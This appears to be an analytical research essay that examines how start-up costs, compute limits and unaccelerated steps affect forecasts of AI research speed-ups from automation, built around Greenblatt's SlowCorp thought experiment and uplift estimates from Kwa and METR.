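An AI researcher waiting for a 16-hour run could do 33 working days' worth of planning for the next one. Preparing a response to every possible result would save very little time, because the thinking between runs takes only 29 minutes. To be useful, the planning has to lead to better experiments. Forethought's interviewees were also divided on how much better design would help. One thought that near-perfect design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", while another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value and that AI could pick more of them.

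An automated researcher could start follow-up experiments before the first result arrives. If each experiment has two possible results and each result calls for a different next experiment, five steps in sequence take five runs, while running every branch at once takes 31. The work finishes in a fifth of the time, but it needs 31 times as many chips while it lasts and about six times as much computation in total. This approach is impossible if a later run needs the model that an earlier one produces.

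Switching between projects makes fuller use of a researcher's time. If each 16-hour run needs an eight-hour working day of thinking, one AI researcher could look after 34 projects, which a person would do much less well. The AI would have to reload a project's record each time it returned to it, but half an hour of reading would take only about 6 per cent of the eight hours.

Each of those projects still moves only 1.5 times as fast as a person's. The researcher divides its fiftyfold speed among 34 projects, so most of its serial advantage becomes parallel labour. If the projects overlap enough for λ to be 0.5, the 34 count as about six, and the researcher achieves 8.5 times as much as one person instead of fifty times. AutomatedCorp would have nearly seven million projects open, which might well exceed the ceiling on parallel work that Trammell describes.

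AutomatedCorp would also run short of chips. The real company it represents has 10 million of them, and Greenblatt assumes a fifth are used to run the researchers. That leaves little more than one chip for each of the seven million projects. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100-years of computation for every year of a person's work, while AutomatedCorp has one. Switching helps when runs are long, but it doesn't shorten a queue for chips.

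Smaller experiments ease both problems. To get one result per working day of thinking, an AI researcher needs runs that take about 29 minutes. Forethought's interviewees said that small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, so automation would speed them up most. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, although it works for GPT-4.

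Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for experiments that are large today. Greenblatt imagines that AutomatedCorp could train a model roughly as good as GPT-4 with 15,000 H100-hours. On 100 chips, that would take about six days, in which an AI researcher could do more than a working year's work. If the run could be spread across 10,000 chips, it would take an hour and a half, or about three working days for the AI researcher, but it would use the chips of 200 researchers.

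A company can also pause a copy that is waiting for an experiment's result. People draw a salary while they wait, but a paused copy uses no computing power. Greenblatt estimates that one fast automated researcher needs about ten H100s. The company can use those chips for the experiment and restart the copy when the result arrives, so the wait delays the project without wasting labour.

### Which costs are left?

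| Cost | For a person | For an AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the project | Every newcomer pays it | One copy pays it for all |
| Returning after a break | Minutes, or longer after a long absence | Almost none while the record fits in the window |
| Nights and fatigue | About two-thirds of the day | None, but the factor of fifty already includes this |
| Keeping a year's experience | Gradual forgetting | Lost detail, and unreliable use of old lessons |
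| Combining separate work | Meetings and reading | Reading, within a limited window |
| Waiting for experiments | Partly hidden overnight | Much longer in thinking time |
| Errors in shared training | Usually affect some newcomers | Can affect every copy at once |

The effect of waiting on the comparison between a year and a week depends on whether the deadline is measured in real time or in the researcher's thinking time. An AI researcher at fifty times human speed gets through a working week in 2.4 hours and a working year in five days. If the limit is in real time, the one-week effort is too short to finish a single 16-hour run, while the one-year effort is long enough for seven. No number of separate one-week efforts could then replace the year. If the limit is a week of thinking, the company can pause each copy during its runs, and the one-week effort can include as many long experiments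 as the chips can handle.

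## How far do start-up costs change forecasts of faster AI research?

Greenblatt uses SlowCorp to argue that full automation would make AI research at least about ten times as fast. The argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole week of progress in at most about a tenth of its year. In that sense, SlowCorp is at least ten times slower.
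2. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp changes the same things in the other direction, by similar or larger amounts.
3. Today's AI companies don't happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.
4. AutomatedCorp should therefore be at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp.

Greenblatt's best guess is twenty, but the argument supports only ten. By the same argument, a reader who thinks SlowCorp would achieve nearly as much as NormalCorp should expect little from AutomatedCorp.

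Start-up costs weaken the second premise. If people spend half of an isolated week getting started, NormalCorp has about a hundred times as much useful time as SlowCorp, while AutomatedCorp has about fifty times as much as NormalCorp. Using NormalCorp's advantage over SlowCorp to estimate AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp then gives too high an estimate.

### Is today's amount of labour special?

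Greenblatt designed the companies to offset another difference between the two steps. Extra workers add less as a company grows, so NormalCorp has only five times SlowCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has fifty times NormalCorp's. The extra staff are worth a factor of about 3.1 in the lower step (5^0.7, using a parallelization exponent of 0.7) and about 3.2 in the upper step (50^0.3, using an exponent of 0.3).

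Differences in skill are harder to balance. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of its best researchers. If a few outstanding people produce most of a company's ideas, losing them could hurt far more than gaining thousands like them would help. Greenblatt considered making all of SlowCorp's researchers worse and making AutomatedCorp's best researchers superhuman by the same amount. But readers would find that harder to picture, and Greenblatt expects early automated companies to have many researchers who match the best humans rather than a few who far exceed them.

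Labour and computation might be balanced so that a large cut in either would do much more harm than an equally large increase would do good. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water, for example, grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computation available for it grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years or so to 2025, and a narrow balance could hardly have survived that. Companies also can't buy much faster or much better employees at any price, so nothing suggests that people already work at the speed beyond which going faster would hardly help.

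One commenter objected that research may be limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which has not grown. Greenblatt replied that automated researchers could aim for smaller models. Using a thousandth of the training computation would set them back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which seemed acceptable. The commenter agreed that this was plausible. But another participant pointed out that many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and guessed that developers usually test new methods within a factor of a hundred of the final scale.

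Greenblatt also defends the third premise more generally, by imagining aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do. Their researchers are only as good as our median ones, but they have about as much computing power. For them, going from a normal company to an automated one would be much like going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. If our guess about SlowCorp is right, an alien who argued that faster researchers would hardly help would be wrong. Greenblatt says we can't tell whether we are in the aliens' position, so we should make roughly the same guess for both steps.

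That is a good answer to someone who says only that the benefits of labour must run out eventually. Greenblatt accepts that it would fail if experiments, or a detailed understanding of how research works, showed that the benefits run out at about the present level. It also doesn't address start-up costs, because we already know a week is awkwardly short for people doing research.

### What is half a lost week worth?

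Losing half of its working time wouldn't halve SlowCorp's progress, because research also depends on computation. Redwood Research published a rough formula of Greenblatt's, which Kwa later applied to Anthropic:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

Labour here means how fast the staff work, and computation means the chips available for experiments, each measured as a multiple of its starting level. Doubling both doubles research speed. Doubling labour alone makes research 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast.

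The companies differ in how long they have but not in their total computation. If a company has T weeks and total computation C, it can use C/T each week, so with labour L its total progress is

T × L^0.55 × (C/T)^0.45 = (T × L)^0.55 × C^0.45.

Fifty times as much time therefore yields 50^0.55, or 8.6, times as much progress. NormalCorp's larger staff raises that to about 16, before accounting for their greater skill. The formula also gives about 16 for AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp. These figures fit Greenblatt's guesses of at least ten and about twenty, but don't independently support them, because Greenblatt guessed the exponents too.

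If getting started takes half of SlowCorp's week and almost none of NormalCorp's year, the lost time accounts for a factor of about 1.5 of the slowdown. If the tenfold guess included this factor, the slowdown without start-up costs is 10/1.46, or about sevenfold. Giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computation has the same effect on the formula.

The correction varies with the start-up cost and with how much research depends on labour. Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible.

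| Start-up cost | Tenfold guess becomes, if the exponent is 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 day | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| 2.5 days | 8.1 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 4 days | 6.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Gradual rise to full speed over a month | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

For experienced researchers who start on a new question, a start-up time of one to four days seemed plausible, so in the middle column a guess of ten falls to between nine and four. If SlowCorp's staff can carry on with familiar work, the correction is negligible. Readers who managed to ignore start-up costs when they made their guess, as Greenblatt and Lifland asked, do not need the correction, because it would remove the same loss twice.

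These numbers are only illustrative. Greenblatt trusts the formula for changes of less than about thirtyfold, but SlowCorp and NormalCorp differ about 150-fold in time and staff combined. Over a change that large, the choice of exponent matters far more than start-up costs do. SlowCorp is less than five times slower than NormalCorp with an exponent of 0.3, but 34 times slower with an exponent of 0.7.

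Economists haven't settled how well labour can replace computation in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave different answers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest randomly assigning labour and computation to research teams. They also suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both. If managers said that doubling labour would make research 1.46 times as fast, that would match Greenblatt's exponent.

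### When the chips sit idle

The calculation assumes that SlowCorp loses people's time but no computation. Another commenter pointed out that if its staff spend a day deciding what to run, its chips may sit idle. With 500 million chips, one idle day wastes as much computation as NormalCorp uses in about seven weeks. AutomatedCorp largely avoids this problem because it can use the same chips to run its researchers and their experiments.

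If the chips sit idle for half the week and SlowCorp can't make up the lost computation, it loses half its progress. The tenfold guess then becomes fivefold instead of sevenfold. The correction is therefore larger for readers who pictured a confused first few days with nothing running than for readers who pictured staff queuing up routine experiments while they read.

The correction could change what the thought experiment implies about the period after automation. In the discussion, Greenblatt said that an acceleration of more than about fifteenfold would make a software intelligence explosion likely, meaning a runaway improvement in AI that comes from better software, without needing more chips. If the best guess of twenty contains the same bias as the guess of ten, a start-up cost of one day lowers it to about 18, and a start-up cost of half a week lowers it to about 14. The lower estimate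 falls below Greenblatt's threshold, but neither the estimate nor the threshold is precise enough for a difference of one to mean much.

The effect on overall AI progress is smaller because some of that progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to more training computation. If training computation keeps growing at its usual rate, making research 10 times as fast makes overall progress 7 times as fast, while making research only 6.8 times as fast makes overall progress 4.9 times as fast.

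### Do fifty years restore the balance?

If fifty years of research are worth more than fifty times one year, AutomatedCorp also gets a bonus, and the two steps, from one week to one year and from one year to fifty, become more alike. But Greenblatt and Lifland expect the lower step to remain "more brutal".

The share of the correction that this cancels depends on which work takes more than a year to yield benefits. Greenblatt's formula gives very different answers for the earlier examples of fixed costs, better tools and a power law.

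| Assumption | Extra loss for SlowCorp | Extra gain for AutomatedCorp | What a tenfold guess implies for AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day to get started | 1.13 | 1.00 | 8.9 |
| Half a week to get started | 1.46 | 1.01 | 6.9 |
| One day, or 125 days to build tools that double output | 1.13 | 1.46 | 12.9 |
| Power law with exponent 1.1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 10 |

If start-up takes only days, NormalCorp loses little of its year to it, so AutomatedCorp's fifty years recover almost nothing. If a company can double its output with tools that take half a year to build, AutomatedCorp gains more than SlowCorp lost, and a tenfold guess is too low. But NormalCorp has probably inherited many such tools, and the evidence from research grants on the value of longer periods is weak. So it seems safer to assume, as Greenblatt and Lifland do, that the drop from NormalCorp to SlowCorp is larger than the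 gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, and to treat any extra gain from fifty years as a reason to widen the forecast range.

### Habits and hardware

Like start-up time, a lack of preparation could make a guess about SlowCorp too pessimistic. The commenter who argued that AI companies have adapted to their present ratio of people to chips expected an unprepared SlowCorp to collapse almost immediately. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have invested heavily in automatic searches for good training settings. It would also have learned a year or two earlier to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer.

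The loss from unsuitable habits comes on top of the time spent getting started. For example, if these habits halved the value of the time left after a half-week start, the combined factor would be 4^0.55, or 2.1, and the tenfold guess would fall to 4.7. We have no measurement of the real loss, and the commenter couldn't estimate it.

The slow aliens are an adapted company of this kind. They have always thought at their own speed, so their tools and working habits suit it. Greenblatt's defence therefore supports a comparison with an adapted SlowCorp, not with one suddenly given a week to do a year's research. Anyone who relies on the aliens has to guess separately how slow they would be, and the slowdown would probably be smaller.

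Readers who can't set aside slow networks and late deliveries have a similar difficulty with hardware. When a commenter raised this, Greenblatt replied that network speeds and delivery times probably matter little to AI progress over a year, and that a company that prepared in advance might lose little if they didn't improve.

Greenblatt and Lifland describe SlowCorp in a way that avoids this problem, as equivalent to NormalCorp with fewer and less able employees who work fifty times more slowly. These employees would have ordinary chips for a whole calendar year, so training runs and deliveries would take their usual time. Start-up costs would remain, because someone who needs a day of thinking to get started would spend a fifth of the year on it. If a reader guessed ten for the one-week company and five for the company of slow thinkers, half of the first figure would come from trouble with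 hardware and deadlines.

One commenter would frame the comparison differently. Automation would give a company more researchers, each with longer to think between experiments, so the reverse case is a company with fewer and more distracted researchers. The result then depends on how much an experiment improves when its designer has longer to think. The commenter tentatively expected this benefit to diminish quickly, which would make both steps smaller regardless of start-up costs.

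### Steps that stay slow

Even if SlowCorp's slowdown is a fair measure of how much labour matters, the gain from automation could be much smaller. Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the steps AI doesn't accelerate limit how much research as a whole can speed up. AI 2027 projected that research would go 25 times as fast with superhuman AI researchers and 250 times as fast with superintelligent ones. Newman objected that building models involves far more than running experiments. It also requires collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. If AI gave no help with activities that make up 1 per cent of the work, research could never go more than 100 times as fast.

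If 1 per cent of the work did not speed up and everything else went fifty times as fast, research as a whole would still go 34 times as fast, so a remainder of that size is not a serious obstacle to a tenfold or twentyfold gain. A remainder of 3 per cent would lower the overall gain to about twenty times, and 8 per cent would lower it to about ten.

When part of a project takes a fixed amount of time, speeding people up also changes the project's length by a smaller factor than slowing them down does. Suppose a tenth of a project's time goes on steps that don't depend on how fast people work. The project would take about 45 times as long if people worked fifty times more slowly, but would finish only about 8.5 times as fast if they worked fifty times faster.

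The same guess of a tenfold slowdown can therefore imply very different speed-ups. If people working fifty times slower would take only ten times as long on a project because most of its time goes on waiting for computers, waiting must take up about 82 per cent of the project's normal length. People working fifty times faster would then finish it only 1.2 times as fast. Under the power formula, a tenfold slowdown implies a tenfold speed-up. The choice between these models changes the forecast far more than lowering the guess from ten to seven. The example of the aliens doesn't settle that choice either, because a company can observe how much of its time goes on waiting.

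Greenblatt replied that AI 2027's milestones already exclude the kind of obstacle Newman had in mind. A superhuman AI researcher, by definition, does everything the best human researcher does, only faster. If it is only as good as people at the last 1 per cent of the work, but thirty times as fast, the ceiling on the overall speed-up rises from 100 times to 3,000. Greenblatt gave the example of copying the thousand best mathematicians a billion times each and running them at a thousand times normal speed. Mathematics, like AI research, involves many different tasks, but the copies could do all of them.

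Newman replied that speed doesn't help when quality is what matters, since many fast researchers may be worth little if they choose bad experiments. Greenblatt agreed that limits on computation could be very important. But better judgement might also overcome some of these limits, because the typical employee of an AI company probably gets about a tenth as much from the same chips as the best employee.

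Newman later accepted that he had misunderstood the milestones. He no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit research once AI reached them, but thought AI might take longer to reach them than he had first assumed. He still found the very large speed-ups hard to believe, citing fixed supplies of computation, data and human experts, and messy work whose results are hard to check. Greenblatt also thought AI 2027's speed-ups were too high, but expected the underlying research to need somewhat less human work than AI 2027 assumed.

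This change moves the difficulty from after full automation to before it. Newman's original objection doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp, whose researchers match the world's best by assumption, but it does apply to companies whose AI is excellent at writing code and much worse at other work, which better describes companies in 2026.

### From faster researchers to faster research

Such companies provide the only direct evidence on how much faster labour speeds up research. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift, the serial gain from AI, starts from a report by Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time on code and that AI gives no help with the rest. Research output per person is then

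code^0.5 × other work^0.5,

so eight times as much code makes each researcher 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. The result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than this formula assumes. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps most with less important code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Greenblatt's formula reduces the gain again. It applies the same exponent of 0.55 as in the SlowCorp example, where halving the time led to a 1.5-fold loss. Without extra computation, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make research 1.77 times as fast. To double research speed, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

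Others at METR disagree with Kwa's estimate. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, thought Kwa was reading too much into one measure. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as verbose as people's and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold.

| Quantity | Eight times as much useful code | Kwa's central estimate | Rush's figure for code |
|---|---|---|---|
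| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Speed of research | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The last two rows use Greenblatt's exponent and his two-thirds share for algorithms. Kwa acknowledges the problems Rush raised, and adds that people may write more code partly because AI has made it fun. But code output was rising so quickly that the increase had probably passed tenfold by the end of the quarter, and AI also helps with work other than code.

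Surveys give similar but less reliable numbers. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied their speed by a median of 3, but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They recalled a value multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Value may have risen less than speed because many of the tasks they did faster weren't worth much.

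As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, included no newer estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic. Kwa's figure describes a period that ended in June, so it shouldn't serve as an estimate for the end of the year.

Forecasters also disagree about how much uplift it would take to double overall AI progress, which includes gains from larger training runs. Redwood Research estimates about 5.3-fold and interprets the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eightfold. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos and said that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which taken literally means about fortyfold. Redwood Research considers this far too high, unless the survey behind Anthropic's fourfold figure measured something much looser than serial speed.

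### Would the acceleration continue?

Progress may stop accelerating after a large initial speed-up if further improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising.

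In a METR note that shares the paper's title, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe this calibration as a loose first draft. They consider the most uncertain link to be the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If start-up costs take the same share of working time however capable the models are, they lower research speed by a constant factor and leave the percentage gain from each new model unchanged. In that case, SlowCorp's lost half-week affects the size of the first jump in research speed, but not whether research keeps accelerating.

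The percentage would change if better models shortened the start-up time. For a team that begins a new project every week, cutting start-up from two days to one would raise useful time from three days to four and, with Greenblatt's exponent, make research about 17 per cent faster. For a team that spends all year on one project, the same cut would make research only 0.2 per cent faster.
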